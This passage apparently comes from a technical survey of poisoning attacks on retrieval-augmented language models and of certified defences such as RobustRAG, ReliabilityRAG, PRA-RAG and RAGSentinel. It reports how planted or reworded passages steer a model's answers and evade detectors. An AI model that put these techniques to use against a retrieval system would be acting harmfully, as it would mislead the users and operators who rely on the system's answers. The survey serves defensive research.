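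Dahal and Xiong examined 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA that each used five planted passages, showing Llama 3 8B those passages one at a time. In all 96, at least one passage was enough by itself to reproduce the wrong answer. Five passages may therefore do more harm mainly because they displace genuine evidence, not because the model needs to read the claim five times.

These counts include responses that mention the attacker's claim in order to reject it. With one planted passage, 60 of Llama 3 8B's HotpotQA responses contained the wrong answer, but the judging model classified only 35 as endorsing it. It marked another 9 as uncertain, so the true number of endorsements may be somewhat higher.

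Adding genuine documents protects a language model less than it would protect a majority vote. *MIRAGE* planted one document in a biomedical corpus and increased the number of documents with the correct answer from one to five. A majority vote over all six documents, if all were retrieved, would reject the planted answer 5 to 1. With the language model, the attack success rate fell only from 78.3% to 63.0% for attacks on individual facts, and from 46.8% to 37.6% for attacks on whole documents.

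Attacks on a system that answers questions about construction regulations had a weaker effect. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), the attacker tried to replace a specific value in the answers to two groups of 75 questions, with each question asked three times. Increasing the planted passages from one to five raised the attack success rate from 16.0% to 21.8% in one group and from 10.7% to 26.7% in the other. The correct value disappeared much more often. In the first group, it was missing from 40% of answers with one planted passage and 60% with five, even though the planted passages made up fewer than half of the references cited.

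Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured the effect of each additional corrupted passage in a September 2026 study. The system retrieved three passages, and simple rules then changed a name or a number in them or inserted a negation. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions. Right and wrong answers can stand in for two labels here, though the model could also decline to answer:

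| Corrupted passages out of 3 | Correct answers lost (95% interval) | Answers that repeat a planted value | Answers that decline to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% (0.0–1.3%) | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% (25.0–47.6%) | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% (40.1–66.5%) | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% (51.5–92.0%) | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column counts questions that the model answered correctly with clean passages but not with corrupted ones. In many of these cases, the model refused to answer. If a moderation system sends refusals to a human, this kind of attack would more often create extra work than produce the attacker's label.

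The study used only 37 distinct questions and one model, and the intervals are wide. The rows also contain different mixtures of questions, because the rules could change a passage only if it contained something suitable to change. In the case of the 35.7% loss with one corrupted passage, that passage may have been the only one with the answer, so the result doesn't necessarily show that it outweighed two good ones. Fasolino replaced an earlier version of the study after finding a corrupted passage in its supposedly clean baseline, and withdrew that version's ranking of the three rules.

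The model was instructed to answer only from the passages, and it followed this strictly. When given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined every question, although it answered 83.7% of them correctly with no passages and a different instruction. A system with a looser instruction might tolerate more corruption on familiar facts, because the model could fall back on what it learned in training.

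Planted passages can also become harder to detect as their number grows. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores, set to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean queries. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, each detector caught 59 of the attacker's 60 answers with one planted passage, but none of 96 with five. This is probably because a single planted passage stands out from four ordinary ones, while five planted passages have similar scores.

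### Do newer models tolerate more?

Larger models have resisted some attacks better. Yu and colleagues built attacks on Llama 2 7B and tested them against larger versions on RTE. The success rate was 6 points lower on average for the 70B model than for the 13B model. GPT-4 also lost less accuracy to ICLPoison than the smaller open models did. But both experiments used examples built for another model, so attacks optimised against the larger model itself might succeed more often.

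Ordinary, persuasive text transfers more easily. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, one planted passage raised the number of answers containing the attacker's claim by 43 for Llama 3 8B and by 49 for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model gave the wrong answer less often without an attack, but the planted passage affected it no less.

Some evidence suggests that newer models are more likely to decline to answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested six models against five attack methods and reports that OpenAI's gpt-5-mini mostly abstained, while the open-weight models often followed the planted answer. Abstaining makes it harder for an attacker to make the model give a chosen label, but not necessarily harder to stop it from giving the correct one. The curves above are for Llama and Mistral models from 2024, so the tolerance of the strongest 2026 models could be quite different.

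## What can be guaranteed for retrieval-augmented language models?

A system can limit how much one passage changes a language model's answer by having the model read the passages separately and then combining its answers, much as kNN counts votes. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a system, RobustRAG, and proved a certificate for it in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*.

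### A vote among separate answers

RobustRAG splits the k retrieved passages into groups that are consecutive in the ranking. The model answers the question once for each group, given only that group's passages, and may reply "I don't know". If the answer comes from a fixed list, as in a multiple-choice question, the system takes a majority vote.

A planted passage can corrupt only the group it is in. Suppose there are $m$ groups and all the clean ones give the same answer. At worst, $e$ planted passages land in $e$ different groups, which leaves $m-e$ votes against $e$. The answer is safe if

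$$m - e > e$$

For ten passages this gives:

| Passages per group | Groups | Planted passages tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 (ordinary RAG) | 1 | 0 |

Putting more passages in each group lowers the number of poisoned passages the system can tolerate, but it gives the model more text for each answer. In one version of RobustRAG, Mistral 7B lost seven percentage points of clean accuracy on a set of news questions when it answered from each passage separately. Groups of three removed that loss but lowered certified accuracy.

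Groups of two or more also need stricter agreement. A passage planted at rank 1 pushes every other passage down one place, so the passages originally ranked 1 to 5 are no longer paired as (1, 2) and (3, 4) but as (2, 3) and (4, 5). These new pairs are clean, but the model may answer differently from them. The tolerance of two therefore requires the same answer from every clean pair that the attack can create.

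Clean passages seldom all agree. For groups of one passage, Xiang and colleagues reason that $e$ planted passages push out the $e$ lowest-ranked clean ones. The winning answer must then lead the runner-up by more than $e$ votes among the $k-e$ clean passages that remain. Applied to kNN, this rule gives the tolerance to additions found earlier.

Passages that don't contain the answer lower the tolerance further, because the model abstains on them. If only three of ten passages are useful, the vote is 3 to 0. The system then tolerates two planted passages if the useful ones rank highest, but only one if they rank lowest, because each planted passage then pushes one out. Retrieving more passages helps only if some of the extra ones contain the answer.

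### Answers in free text

A plain vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. It extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and keeps those that occur in at least

$$\min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

answers, where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passages. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so a keyword that occurs only in one planted answer disappears.

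To certify an answer, the procedure works out which keywords the attacker can control. A keyword always survives if the clean answers alone bring it up to the threshold, and never survives if they leave it short by more than the number of planted passages. The attacker can decide whether each of the remaining keywords survives, so the procedure runs the model on every combination of them and records the worst result. Fifteen such keywords give 32,768 combinations, and if there are more than fifteen, the procedure certifies nothing.

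The published procedure seems to lack a necessary check that the threshold exceeds the number of planted passages. Suppose four clean passages and one planted passage produce answers, and the model abstains on the rest. The threshold is then 0.2 × 5 = 1, so a keyword that occurs only in the planted answer survives. The procedure misses this case because it checks only keywords from clean answers. It should certify nothing for such a question. The experiments may still have handled this correctly.

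The other version combines probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG adds up these probabilities over the separate passages and, for short answers, picks the token with the largest total. Each passage contributes between 0 and 1 to a token's total, so a planted passage can reduce the leader's margin by at most 1. If $A$ and $B$ are the two largest totals from the clean passages that remain, the token is safe when

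$$A - B > e$$

Suppose each of ten clean passages gives "Everest" a probability of 0.8 and its closest rival 0.1. If four passages are replaced with planted ones, the six remaining clean ones give a margin of 4.2, which exceeds the 4 that the planted passages can offset. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the system tolerates only two planted passages, although all ten clean ones favour "Everest" and a plain vote would tolerate four. The condition must also hold for every token of the answer.

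### What RobustRAG's certificate covers

Xiang and colleagues used ten passages in groups of one and certified answers against one planted passage, with any text and at any rank. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on 100 questions per dataset:

| Questions and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (news), multiple choice, vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
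| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |

The certificate is strongest for multiple choice, where the answers are labels. For short answers, a response counts as correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also mentions the attacker's answer.

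Actual attacks did less damage than the certified worst case. With one planted passage, the keyword version using Llama 2 still answered 64% of the RealtimeQA short-answer questions correctly, while its certified accuracy was 34%. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

A passage planted in the corpus can fill only one place in the retrieved set, so with an exact search the certificate also covers an attacker who adds one passage to a corpus of any size. The procedure needs the clean passages and the correct answer, so it can evaluate a system on test questions but cannot certify a live query. When the answers are labels, an operator can instead apply the vote-gap formula to the separate answers, which works even if some of the passages are already poisoned.

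RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per query as ordinary RAG. It makes ten model calls, but each one reads a single passage and they can run in parallel. The main limitation is that the answer may be spread across several passages, a case Xiang and colleagues leave to future work.

### The largest set of documents that agree

Reducing each document to an answer or a few keywords discards information. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use separate answers only to choose documents, then give the model the full text of the chosen ones:

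1. The model answers the question from each document alone, and the system drops documents that produce "I don't know".
2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system draws a graph in which each document is a point and a line joins two documents whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them, and the language model answers from that set.

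If several sets are equally large, the system compares their highest-ranked documents first. In an example with five documents, two of them corrupted, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are the same size, and the system chooses {1, 2, 3}. By the same rule, it would choose {1, 9, 10} over {2, 3, 4}.

Suppose clean documents never contradict each other and every planted document contradicts every clean one. The clean documents then form a consistent set of size $k-e$. Any consistent set with a planted document in it can contain no clean ones, so it has at most $e$ members. The largest set is exactly the clean documents whenever

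$$e < \frac{k}{2}$$

With ten documents, ReliabilityRAG tolerates four poisoned ones, the same as RobustRAG with groups of one. If the answers are labels, two documents contradict each other exactly when their labels differ, so the largest consistent set is the one with the most common label. ReliabilityRAG is then equivalent to a majority vote with ties broken by rank.

The guarantee depends on a coherent majority among the retrieved documents. If six of ten clean documents give a current figure and four give an outdated one, an attacker can plant two documents that repeat the outdated figure. If these displace two of the six, the outdated figure wins by 6 to 4. The method also counts each document separately even when several share a source, so copies of one honest mistake can form the majority.

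A planted document might also evade the comparison if it leads the model to the correct answer when read alone and misleads it only when read with other documents. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack must produce an answer that differs from the clean ones, but their test compares only the answers from isolated documents. Such an attack may be hard to carry out, since passages designed to work only in combination rarely succeeded in the tests by Dahal and Xiong described earlier. If a planted document does evade the comparison, the model reads it alongside the others and the vote no longer limits its influence.

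In the experiments, the system retrieved ten documents and the attacker replaced one with a document containing instructions to the model. These are the accuracies on 500 Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | No attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

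ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack, probably because the model still reads whole documents. It needs about one model call per document, plus a final call. With ten documents, it also compares 45 pairs of answers.

### When the contradiction test makes mistakes

Real contradiction detectors make errors. Shen and colleagues prove a second theorem for a detector that wrongly reports a contradiction between clean answers with probability at most $\epsilon_1$, and misses one between a clean and a planted answer with probability at most $\epsilon_2$. At most a fifth of the documents may be corrupt. With $m$ clean documents, the error rates must satisfy

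$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

where $\mu$ is below one half, $\delta$ is small and $e$ is here the constant 2.718. The probability that a planted document gets through then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

For ten documents with two corrupt, and $\mu = 1/4$, the detector may raise false alarms on at most about 3% of clean pairs and miss at most about 23% of real contradictions. The false-alarm limit becomes stricter as more documents are retrieved. The detector used in the experiments classified about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores cover three relations between sentences, so they don't translate directly into either error rate, and they don't show that the detector meets the limits.

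The theorem also gives no useful figure for small retrieved sets. One step of the proof bounds the probability that false alarms break up the clean set. With eight clean documents and $\mu = 1/4$, that bound is 75%, and it falls to 5% only with about 90 retrieved documents. But the exact search for the largest set checks every subset, which is practical only up to about 20 documents.

For smaller sets, Shen and colleagues simulated the graph 5,000 times per setting, with 5% false alarms and either 20% or 40% missed contradictions. Planted documents almost never got into the largest set when up to about 3 of 10 documents, or 7 of 20, were planted. The theorem and the simulations both assume that errors on different pairs are independent. An attacker who finds one wording that evades the detector can use it in every planted document, so the errors may well occur together.

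### Using rank as evidence

For larger retrieved sets, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples of documents, gets an answer from each sample and looks for the largest consistent set of samples. It draws higher-ranked documents more often. If planted documents have a share $\eta$ of the total weight, a sample of two is clean with probability $(1-\eta)^2$. More than half the samples will be clean in the long run if

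$$(1-\eta)^2 > \frac12, \quad\text{or}\quad \eta < 29.3\%$$

At $\eta = 10\%$, about 81% of samples are clean. With 20 samples, the probability that too few are clean is then at most 2.1%.

In the experiments, the system retrieved 50 documents, and each had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The top three documents have 27% of the total weight, the top four have 35%, and the bottom 38 have 28%. Given enough samples and a perfect contradiction test, the system can therefore tolerate three planted documents at the top of the ranking, or 38 at the bottom.

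The one-half limit on aggregation rules doesn't apply here, as long as the attacker cannot manipulate the ranking. That assumption is plausible for web search, where companies have spent decades fighting such manipulation, but not for a moderation library that ranks posts by similarity.

### A ball around more than half the subsets

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings instead of answers. The system retrieves K texts, usually eight, and forms every subset of $n$ texts, usually three. It joins the embeddings in each subset into one vector. It then looks for the subset whose vector is at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the subset vectors, measuring distance as the angle between vectors. It averages the embeddings in that subset, giving more weight to texts similar to the query, and passes the average to the language model.

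For the proof, more than half the subsets must be free of planted texts. With $e$ planted texts, the condition is

$$\binom{K-e}{n} > \frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

where $\binom{K}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ texts from K. For subsets of three, this gives:

| Texts retrieved | Subsets | Planted texts tolerated | Clean subsets at that number | Clean subsets with one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
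| 8 | 56 | 1 | 35 | 20 |
| 12 | 220 | 2 | 120 | 84 |
| 16 | 560 | 3 | 286 | 220 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 3 | 680 | 560 |

For large K, the share of planted texts $p$ must satisfy $(1-p)^3 > 1/2$, which means $p$ is below about 20.6%. Larger subsets lower this limit, as larger groups do in RobustRAG, because each planted text corrupts more subsets.

The theorem limits how far planted texts can move the chosen subset's vector, but it does not guarantee a label. The vector can move at most three times the radius of a second, larger ball. With K = 8 and one planted text, that ball must contain 50 of the 56 subset vectors, so the limit is loose. On MS-MARCO under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average limit was 1.37 radians (78 degrees) for Mistral 7B and 1.91 radians (109 degrees) for Vicuna 7B. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero. Even a small angle would not determine the label,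 because the proof does not limit how much the language model's output changes when the vector moves. The theorem also covers the long joined vector, while the model receives a weighted average of its parts.

A clean majority of subsets doesn't ensure that the chosen subset is clean either. With one planted text among eight, 21 subsets contain it and 35 don't. The smallest ball containing 29 of these 56 subset vectors could include all 21 with the planted text and only 8 clean ones. To rule this out, Tan and colleagues assume in an appendix that most clean subsets lie inside some ball and that every subset with a planted text lies outside it by a clear margin. Elsewhere they write that the method does not assume strict separation. The two statements are compatible only if the limit on movement relies on the count of clean subsets and the claim that the system picks clean texts relies on the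 separation.

The separation assumption is hard to defend for a classifier with stored labels. If the embedding covers only the text, an attacker can change a post's label without changing its embedding, and no method that uses only the embeddings can detect the change.

The main experiments used a nominal poisoning rate of 20%, which rounds down to one text in eight, the most that the theory tolerates. *PRA-RAG* reports an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71% in its summary. In its detailed results for PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, the success rate is 1% and the accuracy is 63% for Mistral 7B and 68% for Vicuna 7B. These results agree with the theory but do not test its limit, because they include no case just beyond it.

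Other experiments used four planted texts among 20. Only 560 of the 1,140 subsets of three are then clean, slightly too few to meet the theorem's condition, and only 28% of subsets of five are clean. The attack success rate still stayed between 0% and 3%. The theorem can't explain this low rate, but the planted texts may have been easy to separate from the clean ones.

Part of the protection seems to come from averaging the embeddings. When Tan and colleagues gave the model the selected texts instead, attacks succeeded 2% to 13% of the time for the same two models on three datasets, compared with 0% to 3% with averaging. They measured about 6 seconds per query for PRA-RAG and about 26 for RobustRAG. With 16 texts, checking every subset took over a minute on Mistral 7B, while checking a random sample of 200 subsets took about 12 seconds.

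### Distance from a geometric median

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also filters documents by geometry, but it uses each document's effect on a model's internal state. An encoder, separate from the answering model, processes the query alone and then with each document. The change in the encoder's internal state is the document's shift. The system limits unusually large shifts, then subtracts the average shift, which should remove the part due to the documents' shared subject. It then computes the geometric median of what remains and scores each document by its distance from that median and from its nearest neighbours. It passes at most the best-scoring half of the documents to the answering model.

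The theorem guarantees that the selected half contains only clean documents, provided three conditions hold:

- Planted documents make up less than half of the retrieved set.
- The clean documents' remaining shifts point in similar directions, lie close together and have an average clearly different from zero.
- The planted documents' remaining shifts point in sufficiently different directions.

The second condition conflicts with subtracting the average. After that step, all the shifts add up to zero. If $\mu_b$ is the average over the clean documents and $\mu_p$ the average over $e$ planted ones, then

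$$\mu_b = -\frac{e}{k-e}\,\mu_p$$

On a clean retrieved set, $\mu_b$ is therefore exactly zero and the condition always fails. This does no harm by itself, because any selection from a clean set is free of poison. But the condition is also very strict when there is an attack. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two clean documents' shifts. The theorem requires

$$\lVert\mu_b\rVert > \frac{k}{k-2e}\,\Delta$$

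With one planted document among ten, the length of $\mu_b$ is a tenth of the distance between the planted shift and the average clean shift, so that distance must be more than 12.5 times $\Delta$. Clean documents that differ in length, detail or emphasis are unlikely to be that close together. An operator also cannot check this condition on a live query without knowing which documents are planted.

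The filter may still work when the theorem doesn't apply, and in the experiments it often did. With one PoisonedRAG document among ten, RAGSentinel reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 38% to 3% for Llama 3.1 8B, while RobustRAG reduced it to 6%. Both defences had an accuracy of 68%. With Mistral 7B, RAGSentinel had the lower attack success rate, 4% against 11%, but RobustRAG answered more questions correctly, 69% against 63%.

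Reading only half the documents can lower accuracy substantially. Without an attack, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. The other two models lost less accuracy.

RAGSentinel also failed before the planted documents reached half. With two planted documents among ten, attack success stayed below 14% on all three datasets. With four, which the theorem's first condition allows, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one.

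Quan and colleagues also tried three attacks designed with knowledge of the filter, and these raised attack success only slightly. But the attackers had no access to the encoder. The default encoder is a public model, so an attacker who guessed which encoder the system uses could test planted documents against it in advance. The filter adds eleven encoder passes for ten documents and roughly doubled the time per query.

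### Removing one passage at a time

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, offer no proof that planted passages cannot change the answer. Their first layer trains the retriever to rank false rewrites of passages below the originals. The second layer has the model answer from all five retrieved passages, then five more times with a different passage left out each time. Each passage $i$ gets the score

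$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + 0.5\,\max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. The system discards the passage with the highest score.

A system that discards only one passage can catch a single passage that changes the answer by itself. It works less well when planted passages repeat the same claim, because those that remain still support it.

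The filter can also discard the best evidence. If only one clean passage contains the answer, removing it changes the answer a great deal, so the passage gets a high score. Kumar and colleagues argue that a planted passage differs from a useful one because removing it makes the model more certain. But only the second term of the score measures this change in certainty, and the first penalises any passage whose removal changes the answer.

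On Natural Questions, the second layer reduced attack success to zero in every completed test, with 5% to 30% of the examples poisoned. With retriever training alone, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time at 10% poisoning. But the attacks were weak. Even without any defence, they never succeeded against BM25, which retrieves by matching words, at 5% to 20% poisoning, and succeeded only 1.1% of the time at 30%. The planted passages were rewritten by a language model, not optimised to be retrieved, and Kumar and colleagues call testing against PoisonedRAG the most important next step. The experiments don't show that the defence can tolerate even one passage from a determined attacker.

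### The guarantees compared

The counts below assume that the clean items agree as well as each proof allows. Only RobustRAG's certificate covers the answer itself.

| Method | Main assumption | Planted items tolerated | What the proof guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, vote | Clean groups agree by a large enough margin | 4 of 10 in groups of one, 2 of 10 in groups of two | The answer stays the same | One short model call per group; 1.6 times the time of ordinary RAG for single passages |
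| RobustRAG, free text | Clean answers share keywords or next tokens by a large enough margin | At most 4 of 10, often fewer | A minimum quality for the answer | 1.16 to 3.65 times the time of ordinary RAG |
| ReliabilityRAG, perfect contradiction test | Clean answers never conflict with each other and always conflict with planted ones | 4 of 10 | The model reads only clean documents | About 11 model calls and 45 comparisons for 10 documents |
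| ReliabilityRAG, imperfect test | Errors are rare and independent | Up to a fifth of a large retrieved set | The model probably reads only clean documents | The same steps, but exact search is practical only up to about 20 documents |
| ReliabilityRAG, samples of two | The attacker cannot forge ranks, and the contradiction test works | Less than 29.3% of the total weight | Most samples are probably clean, so the system can select clean ones | At least 20 model calls for 20 samples |
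| PRA-RAG | More than half the subsets are clean | 1 of 8 with subsets of three | A limit on movement in embedding space | About 6 seconds per query for 8 texts |
| RAGSentinel | Clean shifts lie very close together and planted ones far away | Fewer than half, if the distances allow it | The model reads only clean documents | 11 encoder passes for 10 documents; about twice the time of ordinary RAG |
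| RAGuard | No theorem | None proved | Nothing | 6 model calls for 5 passages |

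## What if the retrieved items are not independent?

The vote-gap theorem doesn't assume that the stored examples are independent, because its proof only counts changes to a fixed corpus. If a query's neighbours vote 8 to 3, an attacker has to flip three labels to change the result, whether the eight posts labelled "allowed" come from eight strangers or are copies of one message. But attackers rarely change items one at a time, because one upload or stolen account can change many.

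### One upload, several votes

Retrieval systems usually cut long documents into chunks and store each chunk as a separate item, so someone who uploads one long document adds several items. Copies of a text, or many pages on one website, multiply votes in the same way. Call each upload, account or website an act. If one act controls at most $c$ items and the query's tolerance is $t$ items, the label is safe against

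$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{c} \right\rfloor$$

acts, where the brackets round down. Sixteen unanimous neighbours tolerate 7 changed items if ties go against the winner, which gives:

| Items per act | Acts tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 |

A vote of 8 to 3 tolerates two poisoned items, so the certificate does not cover a single document with three retrieved chunks. Without a limit, one document can fill the retrieved set. An operator can lower $c$ by retrieving at most one or two chunks from any document.

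Stolen accounts need a separate count, because some accounts have labelled far more posts than others. If one moderator labelled five of the eight allowed posts, an attacker who takes over that account can turn the vote from 8–3 into 3–8. The vote therefore tolerates two flipped labels but not one stolen account. To find the tolerance in accounts, the operator can rank the accounts by how many neighbours they gave the winning label, then add up those numbers from the top until flipping that many labels would change the result.

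Defences that vote among separate groups can use the same idea. Deep Partition Aggregation normally hashes each example's content to choose its partition. If it hashes the source's name instead, all items from that source go into one partition, and a bad source corrupts only one vote. RobustRAG could likewise put all passages from one website into one group.

### When honest items err together

Even without an attacker, independence affects how wide the vote gap is likely to be. Honest labels can share a mistake if one moderator misread a rule or several people copied the same wrong verdict. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues cite a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy as false stories of this kind on the web.

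The correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two items is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the items are always right or wrong together. If every pair among k items has the same correlation, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent items. This is the effective sample size, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. With k = 21 and $\rho = 0.3$, it is 21/7 = 3. If each item is correct with probability 0.8, the standard deviation of the correct share rises from 0.087 to 0.23. The expected vote is still about 17 to 4, with a tolerance of 6, but the actual votes lie much farther from it. More neighbours hardly help, because $k_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 here.

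How often the gap becomes small depends on why the errors are correlated. In each row below, an item is correct 80% of the time, and in the last two rows the correlation is exactly 0.3:

| How the errors of 21 items are related | Majority wrong | Majority right, but by 5 votes or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| For 30% of queries, all items copy one original; otherwise they are independent | 6.1% | 2.9% |
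| For 45% of queries, each item is right with probability 0.56; otherwise all are right | 13.1% | 22.2% |

In the last row, some posts are hard to judge. An attacker with three flips could then overturn the correct label on 22% of queries, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. Copying instead produces unanimous votes, some of them for the wrong label. Under the vote-gap theorem, a 21–0 vote has a tolerance of 10 even if all 21 labels come from one careless decision.

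Three independent votes would produce a wrong majority 10.4% of the time, which differs from the rate in both correlated cases. The effective sample size gives the exact spread of the vote but only a rough estimate of the risk of a wrong majority. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of research on voting, makes the general point that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation are not enough to determine how often a majority is right.

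Dependence can make a majority vote more accurate. Suppose three voters are each wrong on a third of the questions. The majority is always right if their errors never overlap, right 74% of the time if the errors are independent, and right only half the time if they overlap as harmfully as possible. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, found that the largest gains over individual accuracy come when every pair of classifiers has the same negative dependence. Retrieval seldom produces this pattern, because it selects items for their similarity.

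By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In 1992 Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated voters and derived conditions on their average accuracy and overall dependence under which the majority still does better than the average voter. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017), Pivato proves that a suitable voting rule still converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks as the group grows. A growing corpus doesn't ensure this, since most of the added items may be copies.

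Correlation also changes what a wide gap says about correctness. For independent items with the same accuracy $p$ and two labels, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a gap of $d$ votes is right as

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

At $p = 0.8$, a gap of 5 makes the label 99.9% likely to be correct. But if the neighbours are all copies of one original, a gap of 21 leaves the probability at 80%.

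A test of language models as judges shows how large this difference can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct label. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulation of independent voters with the same error rates. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.8% of the time.

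This result is about judges rather than retrieved items, but it is relevant to systems such as RobustRAG, where the same model reads every passage. The model can make the same mistake on several passages even when it reads them separately.

### When one planted post removes other votes

Systems often process retrieved items before the vote, and some of these steps make the votes depend on one another. Suppose an rNN classifier removes near-duplicates by going through the neighbours from closest to farthest and dropping any post too similar to one it has already kept. The neighbours vote 8 to 3 for "allowed", and no two are similar enough for the filter to drop one. An attacker plants a banned post very close to the query, in the middle of five of the allowed posts and similar to each of them. The filter keeps the planted post and drops those five, so the vote becomes 3 to 4 and the classifier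 bans the query. Without the filter, the classifier would have tolerated at least four planted posts.

In a plain vote, one change can shrink the gap by at most 2. Here the planted post removes five allowed votes and adds a banned one, which shrinks the gap by 6. A gap of 5 is therefore not enough to certify the label against even one change.

A reranker reorders the retrieved posts with a second model. If it scores each post separately, a planted post can take only one place, but a reranker that compares the posts with one another can change many places at once. ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph can do the same, because one planted document can tip the choice between two sets of almost equal size and replace every document given to the model.

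Merging near-duplicates only when their labels agree reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. The attacker can plant an allowed post in the middle of the five others, so that six allowed votes become one and the result is 4 to 3. One more banned post then makes it a tie. A filter that merges only exact copies with the same label avoids this problem, because planting another copy changes nothing, but an attacker can easily evade it by changing a word.

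### Six texts from one attacker

In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. John Douceur named the attack in 2002, when he described it for computer networks. Sybil items look independent but come from a single attacker or origin. An attacker can use a language model to write as many differently worded versions of a claim as needed.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, built a test for such texts. For each of 2,982 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B wrote six passages that support the same wrong answer in different words. A second model, Qwen2.5 72B, rejected a group if three or more of its passages supported only the correct answer. Lee and Kim compared duplicate filters on a subset of 500 questions, using near-identical copies as the other case:

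| Filter | Groups of copies caught | Groups of varied texts caught | Clean pairs on the same topic wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 60% | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |

Comparing embeddings works much better than comparing words, but the false alarms add up across pairs. Ten retrieved passages form 45 pairs. If all the pairs were about the same topic and the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.8% per pair would flag at least one clean pair in over half of all retrieved sets. The attacker also didn't try to evade the embedding filter, so the 85.8% may be too optimistic.

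The test then sorts the model's answers into four types: the correct answer, the attacker's answer, a refusal to answer, and any other wrong answer. To separate the effect of reading from that of retrieval, Lee and Kim fixed the ten passages that the model saw. Six were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were filler. These are the results for Qwen2.5 72B on the same 500 questions:

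| Planted texts | Correct | Attacker's answer | No answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied texts | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

A vote would give the same result for both kinds of text, because each gives the attacker six votes out of ten. The language model gave the attacker's answer almost six times as often when the wording varied than when the text was copied. Yet the copies lowered accuracy slightly more, because they led to more refusals and more unrelated errors. The comparison covers only one model, and the copies are an extreme case that few attackers would choose.

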